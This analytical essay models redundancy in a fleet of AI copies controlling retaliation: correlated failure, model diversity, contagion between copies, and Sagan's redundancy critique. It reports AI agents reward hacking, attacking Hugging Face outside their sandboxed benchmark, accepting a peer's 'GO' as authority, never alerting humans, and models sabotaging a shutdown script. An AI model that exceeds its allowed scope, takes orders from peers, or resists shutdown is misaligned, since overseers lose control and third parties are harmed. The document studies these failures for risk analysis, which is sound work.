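|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 2 | 42.0% | 42.0% | 42.0% |
| 17 | 50.0% | 69.9% | 72.8% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 70.0% | 86.5% |
| No limit | 50% | 70% | 100% |

Testing pairs of copies could not distinguish these three fleets, because a pair behaves the same way in each. But adding copies could raise the chance of retaliation to 80% only in the third fleet.

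Pairwise correlation does limit how bad the ceiling can be. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, derive a bound of this sort for majority votes among AI agents. For a fleet in which the copies are independent once *S* is known, a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) gives

highest possible chance of retaliation ≥ *s* / (*s* + ρ(1 − *s*))

where ρ is the correlation between two copies. With *s* = 0.3 and ρ = 3/7 the bound is 50%, so the first fleet is the worst case. With ρ = 0.1 it is 81%. A cautious owner could plan for the bound, but measuring how often everything fails together would be more informative. Chen recommends the same for groups of models.

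Another common shortcut is to convert a correlated group into an "effective number" of independent members, *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ). Ghanem and Al-Bander use it to show that with ρ = 0.5, any number of auditors is equivalent to at most two independent opinions. The shortcut works for averages, but not for the chance that at least one copy survives. At ρ = 3/7, the effective number can't exceed 2.33, and 2.33 independent copies would give about a 56% chance of retaliation, which isn't the ceiling for any of the three fleets.

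### Not knowing *q* has the same effect as correlation

Copies can be correlated from the owner's point of view even if nothing connects them physically. Suppose the owner is 90% sure that training has removed every tendency to go rogue, so that *q* is zero. The remaining 10% is the chance that training failed and *q* is 0.01. The average is still 0.001, but the chance of a rogue act becomes

U(*n*) = 0.1 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

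| Copies | *q* known to be 0.001 | *q* is 0.01 with probability 10%, otherwise zero |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 10.0% |

As the fleet grows, the chance of at least one rogue act levels off at 10% instead of approaching 100%, because there is a 90% chance that no copy would ever go rogue. But if training did fail, 1,000 copies would produce ten rogue acts on average. The chance also levels off over time. If *q* is this kind of fixed but unknown yearly rate, 20 copies running for 50 years have a 10% chance of a rogue act, compared with 63% in the earlier calculation.

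Anchan and Sen use the same idea in their model of parallel AI agents, which treats the agents as independent once a hidden failure rate is known. The owner of a fleet doesn't know this rate, so each copy's behaviour is evidence about the rest. If one copy goes rogue, the owner learns that training failed, and the estimated risk for every other copy rises from 0.1% to 1%.

This uncertainty hardly affects the best fleet size, which is still 17 when *A* = *B*, because a small fleet's rogue risk is close to *n* times the average *q*, however the uncertainty is distributed. Uncertainty about survival matters far more. Suppose nobody knows whether the enemy has a tool that works on every copy, so the owner thinks *S* is equally likely to be zero or 0.6. The calculation is then the same as in the shared-cause model, and the owner should keep 7 copies.

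Testing can reduce ignorance, though it can't reduce a real shared cause. If the fleet runs for 300 copy-years without a rogue act, the chance that training failed falls from 10% to about 0.5%, and the average *q* falls from 0.001 to about 0.00005. Testing identical copies is efficient because a year with any one of them is evidence about all of them. But a clean record is evidence only about conditions like those of the test.

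### Diversifying the fleet

The obvious remedy for a shared flaw is to use several different models, much as the nuclear triad uses different delivery systems. Ghanem and Al-Bander show that one auditor built from different components than the system it audits can be better than any number of auditors built from the same components. Similarly, if half of attacks disable every copy of a model, the chance of retaliation stays below 50% however many copies of that model there are, while two copies, one from each of two unrelated models, can give a 51% chance.

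Suppose now that a diverse fleet has several groups of copies, and each group runs a different model. An attack has a 0.5 probability of disabling all the copies in a group, independently of the other groups. Otherwise, the group has enough copies that some almost certainly survive. Suppose that rogue behaviour comes entirely from a model's weights, so all the copies in a group go rogue together, with probability 0.001.

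| Different models | Chance of retaliation | Chance of a rogue act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 0.3% |
| 9 | 99.8% | 0.9% |
| 17 | over 99.99% | 1.7% |

Each new model restores some of the value of redundancy but adds another way for the fleet to go rogue. The formula for independent copies applies again, with the number of models in place of the number of copies and a survival probability of 0.5. The best fleet has nine models if *A* = *B* and three if *A* is 1% of *B*.

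Diversity also reduces the number of copies that take part in each rogue act. In a fleet of 45 copies, using nine models with five copies each gives a 0.9% chance that five copies go rogue, while using a single model gives a 0.1% chance that all 45 do. The expected number of rogue copies is the same in both cases. If copies of one model go rogue independently, replacing some of them with an equally safe different model adds no rogue risk.

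The models may not be equally safe. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on reading official chemical records and listing the hazards. On records with more than one hazard statement, GPT-5-mini made no errors in 70 runs, Gemini-2.5-Flash made 7 in 69, and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a much smaller model, made 30 in 70. A majority vote protected against the weakest model's errors but did not clearly beat the best model. If any copy in a fleet can act alone, there is no vote to protect against the least safe one. If nine models each have a *q* of 0.001, the chance of a rogue act is 0.9%, and raising *q* to 0.01 for just one of them doubles that chance to 1.8%.

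A diverse fleet also needs more testing. Bounding one model's *q* at 0.001 takes about 3,000 clean trials, so doing this for nine models takes about 27,000.

Different models may still fail for the same reasons. Tunctürk and colleagues warn that agents built on different models often share prompts, sources of evidence and training data. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a panel of nine AI judges from seven model families that was worth only about two independent votes.

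Copies also share more than their weights. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate the total chance of a shared failure by multiplying the chances that each common component does not cause one, then subtracting the result from 1. Suppose an attack can disable the whole fleet through its weights with probability 0.3, its network with probability 0.2, or its hardware with probability 0.1. The total is 1 − 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 50%. Using different models would remove the first cause and reduce the total to 28%. Keeping one model but spreading it across enough networks and types of hardware to remove the other two causes would reduce it to 30%.

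The second option is almost as good for survival and adds no new model that could go rogue, though every extra network could carry a forged order. If survival became fully independent while rogue acts stayed fully shared, 20 copies would have a 99.9% chance of retaliating after an attack and only a 0.1% chance of a rogue act. This is the best combination available for an owner who cares only about whether any copy acts, but the worst for one who fears all 20 acting at once. The option fails altogether if the enemy finds a way to attack the weights.

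## Evidence on whether copies of one model fail together

How much a fleet loses to shared causes depends on how often its copies fail together. Nobody has measured this for a retaliatory force. The nearest evidence comes from experiments in which several programs, or several copies of a language model, attempt the same task separately and researchers count how often they fail together.

### Twenty-seven programs for one launch decision

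In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software more reliable through N-version programming, in which separate teams write N programs to the same specification and the programs vote on each answer. The vote helps only if different teams make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities write the same program without discussing it. The program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and recorded a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from those of a trusted reference program.

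Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, there would have been only about 127 such tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on a software engineering blog.

To judge whether chance could explain such a gap, Knight and Leveson used the individual failure rates to calculate *P*, the probability that at least two independent programs fail on the same test. In *T* tests, the number of joint failures *K* should then be close to *TP*, and

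*z* = (*K* − *TP*) / √(*TP*(1 − *P*))

gives the distance between them in standard deviations. A *z* above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence. The actual value was 100.51.

Students working separately had made the same mistakes. One part of the task was to check whether three points lie on a straight line, which is true if the angle at any one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student checked for only one of these angles. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people into the same errors. They did not blame the specification, which earlier researchers had already used and corrected.

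Voting still helped, but much less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* puts the average failure rate at 700 per million tests for a single program and 40 per million for a majority vote of three. A vote of three fails when at least two of the programs do. With independent failures, that would have happened about once per million tests. A group led by NASA later ran the same kind of analysis on 20 other programs and also rejected the hypothesis that they failed independently.

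### The same experiment with AI coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with coding agents, language models that can use tools to write and run software. They had 23 models each write the program in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the entry tests, and 27 of those made no errors on the next million tests. On 429 tests, at least two programs failed, compared with 115.36 expected if failures were independent (*z* = 29.20).

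Much of the overlap came from one mistake in geometry. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Programs in all three languages contained this mistake. The 21 programs that failed at least once form 210 pairs, and in 121 of them both programs failed on exactly the same tests.

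Majority voting among three programs cut the mean number of failures from 387.44 per million tests to 130.99, and 68% of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. Ron and colleagues conclude that the method is useful even though failures overlap. But if programs with the same failure rates had failed independently, the mean would have been below one. The trios that did fail averaged 416 failures and none had more than 419, as expected if about 18 of the 48 programs shared a single fault. The total of 429 joint failures does not show how widely that fault had spread, because a test counts once whether two programs fail it or 18 do.

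These tests used random inputs, and the shared fault affected only about 0.04% of them. An attacker who knew about the fault could always choose an input that triggers it, and every program with the fault would fail.

In both experiments, an error in any of the 241 outputs counted as a failure. Most of those outputs are intermediate steps, so a failure did not always mean a wrong launch decision. In the 2026 experiment, each model wrote only one program per language, so the results compare different models or languages and don't show how much repeated runs of one model would differ.

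### Copies of a single model

Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, tested copies of one model directly. They used a version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints. In their version, each player follows one of two hidden conventions for interpreting a hint, and the others have to work out which. Five language models read the opening rounds of 250 four-player games and guessed every player's convention. For each player, the researchers took three separate answers from the same model, one for each teammate observing that player.

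The table covers players who had already received a hint, because only they had given the models any evidence.

| Model | One copy wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent | Equivalent number of independent copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% | 1.64 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 13% | 1.8% | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20% | 12% | 0.7% | 1.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 13% | 9% | 0.2% | 1.16 |
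| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% | 1.11 |

The last column answers a practical question: how many independent copies would be as unlikely to all fail? If one copy is wrong with probability *p*, then *m* independent copies are all wrong with probability *p*ᵐ. Setting this equal to the measured chance that all three are wrong gives

*m* = ln P(all three wrong) / ln *p*

Three fully independent copies would score 3, and three copies that always fail together would score 1.

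Opus 5.5 makes about a third as many errors as GPT-5.4-mini, but three copies of it are all wrong more than half as often as three copies of GPT-5.4-mini. Most of Opus 5.5's errors are ones that every copy makes. When one GPT-5.4-mini answer was wrong about a player, three further answers were all wrong too in 41% of cases, compared with 78% for Opus 5.5. A fourth copy of Opus 5.5 would add almost nothing, because the chance that all four are wrong is still about 9%. Even at its highest effort setting, where Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens (units of text) per answer, its three copies were still worth only 1.10 independent ones.

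Identical weights explain only part of why copies fail together. Some players were hard for any model to read, and Beaumaster and Schrater estimate that this difficulty accounts for most of the joint errors. People also make joint errors because some cases are hard for everyone. Three people labelling the same picture were all wrong 39 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent, and three forecasters were all wrong 2.7 times as often. But copies of the most accurate models failed together more often than difficulty could explain, 66% more often for Opus 5.5.

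Mixing models removed that extra overlap. In teams drawn from four Claude models, all three observers were wrong 7.5% of the time, compared with 9.0% for three copies of Opus 5.5, even though members of the mixed teams made more mistakes on average. When one correct observer is enough, adding a less accurate model that makes mistakes on different cases can be more useful than adding another copy of the best model.

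*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.96 between the errors of three trading signals from language models. At that correlation, the three signals together were worth 1.03 independent voters.

### Choosing models that fail differently

An owner who wants to mix models needs a way to tell which ones fail differently. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for signs of this in ordinary chat responses. They had 38 models answer the same 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how well a compression program could shrink two models' responses together. Responses with a similar structure compress better together than apart. Length and choice of characters also affect compression, so they shuffled each response to estimate their effect and removed it.

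The models then answered questions from ten benchmarks. Pairs whose response structures differed more chose the same wrong answer less often, after controlling for the models' accuracy and for how similar their responses were in meaning. The average correlation was −0.216, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. It was negative on all ten benchmarks but shrank to between −0.11 and −0.13 when the researchers measured similarity of meaning in other ways.

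Groups of five models chosen for this kind of difference produced 11.4 wrong majority votes per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally capable groups. That is a modest gain, and Tieman and Markou have not yet tested the method on agents that use tools. Differences in meaning alone predicted shared errors poorly, so two models can seem quite different to a reader and still fail on the same questions.

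The value of a mixed group also depends on how it combines its answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. That last figure would be the relevant one for a retaliatory fleet during an attack, because the fleet needs only one copy that understands what is happening.

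### The same mistake every time, or only sometimes

Another copy helps only if it might succeed where the first one failed. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measured how consistently a model fails by giving it the same question repeatedly, at least 30 times in most tests. It separated bias, the error in the model's average answer that recurs every time, from variance, the scatter around that average.

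error = bias² + variance

A model's errors on a multiple-choice question are pure bias if it always picks the same wrong option, and mostly variance if it picks a different option each time. When many copies of the model face the same situation, bias acts like a shared cause of failure, while variance acts like independent failure.

Three imaginary models show the difference. Each is wrong 10% of the time overall, and five copies of it face the same situation.

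| When the model is wrong | Share of error from variance | All five copies wrong | At least one copy wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always, in 10% of situations | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Half the time, in 20% of situations | 50% | 0.6% | 19% |
| 10% of the time, in every situation | 90% | 0.001% | 41% |

Testing a single copy would show the same error rate for all three models, so an owner has to repeat each test to tell the models apart. A high share of variance makes it more likely that at least one copy retaliates after an attack, but also that at least one acts without orders.

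Real models can be very close to the first row. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) analysed 2.51 million answers from 15 open models to questions that can only be estimated, not looked up. In a typical model, about 91% of the variation in error came from the average mistake on each question, which every copy shared. Averaging 30 answers from one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%, compared with the 74% to 79% expected if the answers had scattered around the truth.

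The copies failed together because their answers to a given question centered on the same wrong number. Their remaining errors on that question were uncorrelated, and the copies did not influence one another. Raising the sampling temperature to make the answers more random barely helped, changing the team's error by about 1% at most.

Bias and variance may change as models improve. Hägele and colleagues compared open Qwen3 models of different sizes and found that larger models made fewer errors overall. On easy questions, the larger models' remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, the share of error from variance stayed level or rose with size, but this trend was noisy. In all the tasks and leading models they measured, errors were more scattered when a model reasoned for longer or took more actions. They conclude that when advanced AI systems fail on difficult tasks,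 the failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than steady pursuit of the wrong goal.

If that is right, the copies in a fleet would tend to make different errors during a long and confusing crisis. They would be less likely to fail all at once, and more likely to include one that acts without orders. The Hanabi results seem to conflict with this, because the most accurate models shared the most errors. But those were short judgments between two options, more like the easy questions on which larger Qwen3 models also became more consistent.

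Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) dispute this trend in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, reporting that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite on Hägele and colleagues' own data. They also asked models 175 clear questions 20 times each, and had another model sort the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold at once. Leading models averaged only 1.06 positions per question.

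Even with that average, a fleet owner has to worry about a single copy that differs from the rest. Depending on the model, at least one of the 20 answers contradicted the rest on 6% to 29% of questions.

Extra training can make copies of a model less consistent. GPT-4.1 took the same position all 20 times it was asked who it was, but a version trained on insecure code gave five incompatible identities. Training a model narrowly for retaliation might likewise make its copies behave less alike, even though their weights would still be identical. Mixing ordinary data into the training restored consistency in some of the experiments.

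### What carries over to a retaliatory fleet

These experiments bear most directly on whether a copy recognizes that an attack has happened. They are less relevant to whether a copy survives, which depends partly on things they did not test, such as whether its building still has power. In the earlier example, a fifth of the copies still running did not learn of the attack. In Hanabi, 78% of one Opus 5.5 copy's errors were common to all four copies. If copies overlapped as much in the attacks they miss, the whole fleet would miss about 16% of attacks (0.2 × 0.78). The chance of retaliation would then be at most about 84%, and with *A* = *B* the best number of copies would fall from 17 to about 13.

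There is no comparable measurement for unauthorized attacks. The Hanabi error rates are more than a hundred times the *q* of 0.001 in the running example, and very rare failures may not follow the same pattern as common ones. Some evidence suggests that rare failures are more scattered across copies. The small model that Angell and colleagues tested rarely complied with a harmful request on a single try, but over 10,000 tries it complied with most of the requests at least once. Most of those failures were occasional lapses, which one copy might make while the others refused.

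Unclear instructions can also make copies act differently. Graham and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which models often sabotaged a script meant to shut them down. The resistance largely disappeared when the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the task. They think the models had resolved an ambiguous instruction differently from run to run.

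If copies share their misjudgments about attacks but depart from orders one at a time, the correlation makes retaliation less reliable without making a rogue act less likely. This pattern is a tentative inference from other kinds of behaviour. Forged orders are a likely exception, because an attacker would look for a forgery that deceives every copy.

The copies in a fleet would also differ more than the ones in these tests, most of which started from identical text, because each might have its own instructions, memories and surroundings. Evidence is mixed on whether different instructions make copies' errors less correlated. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the wording of the prompt accounted for up to 11% of the variation in error in six models. But *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which studied competition mathematics, reports that giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy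 did not solve the problem of shared mistakes. When Beaumaster and Schrater swapped the names of the two conventions for half the copies in each team, the teams still did worse in all 12 comparisons than they would have if their errors had been independent.

Giving copies different evidence may work better. Beaumaster and Schrater recommend getting more evidence in cases that every copy finds hard, or holding back if there is none to get. Copies with separate sensors would not all have to interpret the same ambiguous signal. The owner loses this advantage if an attacker can forge all the signals, or if one mistaken copy persuades the others.

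## Copies that influence one another

So far, each copy's rogue probability *q* has been fixed, regardless of fleet size. That is reasonable only if copies don't influence one another. If a copy is more likely to go rogue after another has, its chance of going rogue rises with fleet size, because there are more copies that might go first.

### How one act can spread

Suppose each copy starts an unauthorized act with probability 0.001, as before. Once any copy has started, each of the others joins with probability *a* = 0.9. A copy can now go rogue by starting or by joining, so its total chance is

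*q*ₙ = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *a* × [1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ⁻¹]

The term in square brackets is the chance that at least one of the other *n* − 1 copies starts. In a fleet of 17, *q*ₙ is about 1.5%, fifteen times the figure for a copy on its own.

| 17 copies | Independent | One shared cause | Contagion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of any unauthorized act | 1.69% | 0.10% | 1.69% |
| Average number of copies involved when one happens | 1.01 | 17 | 15.4 |
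| Expected number of rogue copies | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.26 |
| Chance that all 17 act | almost zero | 0.10% | 0.31% |

Contagion makes rogue acts involve nearly as many copies as a shared cause does, but unlike a shared cause, it doesn't make them rarer, because each of the 17 copies can still start one. All 17 are therefore three times as likely to go rogue together as they would be under a perfectly shared cause.

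The expected number of rogue copies is close to *nq*[1 + *a*(*n* − 1)], so it grows roughly with the square of the fleet size. Doubling the fleet to 34 copies doubles the chance of an unauthorized act but quadruples the expected number of rogue copies, to about 1.0.

If the first launch does all the harm, contagion makes no difference, and 17 copies are still best when *A* = *B*. If every copy that acts does harm *B*, the best number is 16 without contagion and 9 with it. With 9 copies, the expected loss under contagion is 11% of *B*. It would be 26% of *B* for an owner who ignored contagion and kept 17.

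A copy can join a false start without having bad aims. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that an attack is under way, and then learns that at least one of the other 16 copies has retaliated. That would happen in 99.7% of real attacks but only 1.6% of the time without one, so the copy should now think an attack is 87% likely. In a fleet of 100, where false starts are more common, the same news should raise its estimate only to 54%. A copy that doesn't allow for the size of the fleet will join too readily.

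Copies that join may also recruit others. If each rogue copy recruits *R* more on average, and *R* is below 1, a first act in a large fleet leads to 1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*) rogue copies. That is 2 copies if *R* is 0.5 and 10 if it is 0.9. If *R* is 1 or more, the act can spread until no copies are left to recruit or somebody stops it. With *a* = 0.9, *R* stays below 1 only if each copy can influence no more than one other.

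*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) also models the problem as an epidemic, and distinguishes agents that originate an unsafe strategy from agents that adopt one from another agent. Making origination rarer reduces only part of the risk, because it doesn't change how many agents each strategy can affect. The model also includes recovery, in which an affected agent returns to safe behaviour. Recovery would help a fleet only before launch, since a copy that recovers afterwards can't undo the attack.

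Tests of a single copy give no information about *a*, but an owner can measure it with far fewer than the about 3,000 trials needed for *q*. If *a* is near 0.9, 100 trials would be enough to measure it to within about 6 percentage points. In each trial, a copy would see staged evidence that another copy has retaliated. The result would apply only to copies that believe the evidence.

Separating the copies limits the spread. If 16 copies run in four groups of four that can't communicate with each other, the expected number of rogue copies falls from 0.23 to 0.06. But separation also stops copies in different groups from passing on genuine warnings. In the earlier example, a fifth of the running copies never learned of the attack. If informed copies could tell all the others, *s* would rise from 0.3 to nearly 0.375, and the best number of independent copies would fall from 17 to 13.

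### Experiments on spreading misbehaviour

AI agents copy misbehaviour from one another in experiments. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Reward hacking here means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. If *a* were 0.44, the expected number of rogue copies in a fleet of 17 would be 0.14, still eight times the figure for independent copies.

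Condemning the cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, but most also copied one labelled as rejected, and 34% cheated after an AI reviewer rejected the cheat. An owner who catches a rogue copy and tells the others what it did might therefore spread the behaviour. But agents may copy cheating on a test more readily than launching an attack, which is a much bigger step.

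*Mind Viruses* (2026) describes ideas that spread between agents and can redirect small groups toward goals unrelated to their tasks. Some affected agents discussed converting the others or "purging" them. Repeating the original instructions may not help. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026), agents in three-player games drifted toward antisocial behaviour, and repeating their instructions often made the drift worse.

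### The Hugging Face attack of July 2026

The largest documented case of AI agents drawing one another into unauthorized action is the attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. Two researchers from METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying it. Their findings appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

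OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks agents to break into software using one specified weakness. Each agent was meant to work in isolation. By the benchmark's own estimate, 30% to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. On July 8, one of them left a request for help where others could find it. Within hours, more than 50 agents were using the same place as an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 had used it by July 13, and about 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

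Very few agents started the attack, but most of those that learned of it joined. One agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems early on July 11, and another confirmed that it worked and told the board. The share of agents on the board taking part then rose quickly from about 20% to over 90%. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined, though some may have taken part only briefly.

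The 0.9 in the contagion model matches that figure, but it is not a reliable estimate of how often AI agents in general would join. The 1,200 agents on the board were a small minority of those launched, and most had already been cheating together. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 93% of the tasks discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents with solvable tasks might have joined much less often.

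The agents' stated reasons also suggest that they had much in common before the attack. METR used AI models to classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. Ninety-seven wanted information about, or access to, the program that scored their work, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts. Sixty-six were interested in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 44 were exploring opportunistically. Only 25 mentioned an assignment from another agent, and 21 mentioned helping their peers.

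Most of the agents therefore already had a reason to attack, and the board gave them a way to do it. The impossible tasks were a shared cause, and contagion led the agents to act together. Copies in a retaliatory fleet could be in a similar position if they all suspected an attack and were waiting for confirmation.

The agents often recognized that the attack was outside their assigned task. One noted this but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". In a case OpenAI describes, an agent held back because it had no authority to harm a real system. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorization and continued. For a fleet owner, this is one of the most worrying details, because the agent recognized that it needed permission but accepted it from a peer that had no right to give it.

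Impersonation can cause the same problem. One agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted response. Agents then began signing some of their messages cryptographically, but METR found that one agent apparently acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A copy that responds to messages from other copies can also respond to forged ones, so an attacker may need only to deceive or impersonate one copy.

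Some agents refused to join. METR describes one that judged the activity malicious and decided to stay out entirely. OpenAI says that some agents "walked away", and quotes two of them. Agents could also restrain one another. When one asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset, another vetoed this as social engineering, and the first agent complied. But METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none alerted one, so a copy that refuses to join may not warn its owner about those that do.

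The investigators acknowledge several limits to their work. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying, and could not rule out that it had been deceptive. The investigators also lacked time to check the classification of motives carefully, could not run new tests on the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, and were missing a small share of the messages and activity. The investigation did not cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

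### What a benchmark can show about a fleet

A benchmark run differs from a retaliatory fleet in ways that probably made the agents more likely to join in. They had been told to break into software, so attacking Hugging Face was the same kind of task directed at the wrong target. OpenAI had also trained the main model to persist and to collaborate with other agents, according to CyberScoop's account of the company's technical report. The run lacked many of the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products. In a later test based on the incident, the company found that using ChatGPT's instructions and software could reduce the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

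Joining was also gradual and reversible. An agent could look at what others had found, contribute a little and return to its own task. A copy deciding whether to retaliate faces one very serious choice, which might make it more cautious.

Other differences could make a fleet's copies more likely to join. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, while a fleet's owner might deliberately link copies and train them to trust one another's warnings. Retaliation would also be part of a copy's purpose, so it might see joining as its duty. The attack shows that agents with a common goal can join at very high rates, but it doesn't give a usable value of *a* for a fleet.

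### Sagan's case against automatic redundancy

In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan bases his warning about extra guards at nuclear sites on a broader argument that redundancy can backfire in three ways: hidden common-mode failures, shirking and overcompensation.

A common-mode failure is one with a shared cause. Sagan illustrates this with aircraft engines in a passage that appears in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. An extra engine can keep a plane in the air when the others stop, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. Sagan supposes that 40% of engine failures are destructive in this way. If each engine had a 10% chance of failing, far higher than a real engine's, the chance of losing the plane would be 10.0% with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three. Boeing used a similar analysis, with realistic figures,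 when it chose two engines for its 777.

A flaw in the shared weights is present regardless of the number of copies, but each added copy makes it more likely that a failure will start in one and spread. Contagion affects *q* in this way, and it can affect survival similarly. Suppose that in an attack, each copy has a 1% chance of giving the enemy a way into all the others. If copies otherwise survive independently with *s* = 0.3, the chance of retaliation peaks at 88% with 10 copies, then falls to 84% with 17 and 60% with 50. Beyond 10 copies, adding more makes retaliation less reliable and also increases the rogue risk.

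Shirking means putting in less effort because others will probably do the job. Sagan points out that engineers seldom consider it because spare machine parts don't know about one another. AI copies might know about one another. If a copy watches less carefully for an attack because 16 others are also watching, *s* falls as *n* rises. If it checks an order less carefully because others have presumably checked it, *q* rises. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that something like this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had taken part in reviews, but the spacecraft crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down.

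Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, works out when shirking outweighs the benefit of extra people. Each member of a team looks for errors, which takes effort, and all are punished if everyone misses one. As the team grows, each member's chance of missing an error always rises. The team becomes more reliable only if members save little effort by relaxing further. More precisely, a 1% rise in a member's chance of missing an error must reduce the marginal effort of avoiding it by more than 1%.

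AI agents have so far shown little sign of shirking in this way. METR saw no free-riding on the message board. Agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some risked failing those tasks to run experiments for the group. This willingness to help would be welcome in copies watching for an attack, but it also made the unauthorized attack more effective.

Overcompensation means taking more risks because a backup makes them seem safe. Sagan's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened both rubber seals in a booster joint. Managers who had wanted to postpone the launch changed their minds when an official reminded them that the joint had a backup seal.

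The owner of a fleet is the one most likely to overcompensate. Suppose an owner with 17 copies decides that a 99.8% chance of retaliation is more than enough and spends less on protecting each copy. If *s* falls to 0.14, the chance of retaliation is 92%, the same as with 7 well-protected copies. But the chance of an unauthorized act is still 1.7%, compared with 0.7% for 7 copies.

An owner who feels secure may also take more risks in foreign policy and so face more crises, which raises each copy's yearly *q* if copies are less reliable in a crisis. In the earlier example of a fleet of 20, a second two-week crisis would raise the chance of an unauthorized act that year from 9% to 16%.

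Norman adds that dedicated workers will defeat any security measure that stops them from doing their work, for instance by propping open a locked door. The agents in the Hugging Face attack similarly kept working on impossible tasks long after they should have stopped. Training copies to persist until they retaliate may raise *s*, but it may also make them more likely to get around the controls that keep *q* low.

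### How strong the effects have to be

Sagan's argument shows that extra guards can do harm, but not how often. Bunn replied that it proves only that planners need to think carefully about the number of guards, and noted that Sagan never recommended against adding guards. No public data existed on how strong the three effects are, and a small change in assumptions can reverse the conclusion.

To illustrate shirking, Sagan assumed that a single guard is 75% effective and that each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought it more plausible that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by a constant proportion. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

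| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% per added guard | Each loses 5% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | over 99% |
| 15 | 0% | 70% | over 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a sixth guard makes the whole force useless. As Bunn observes, many sites around the world have large guard forces, which suggests the people who run them don't believe this happens.

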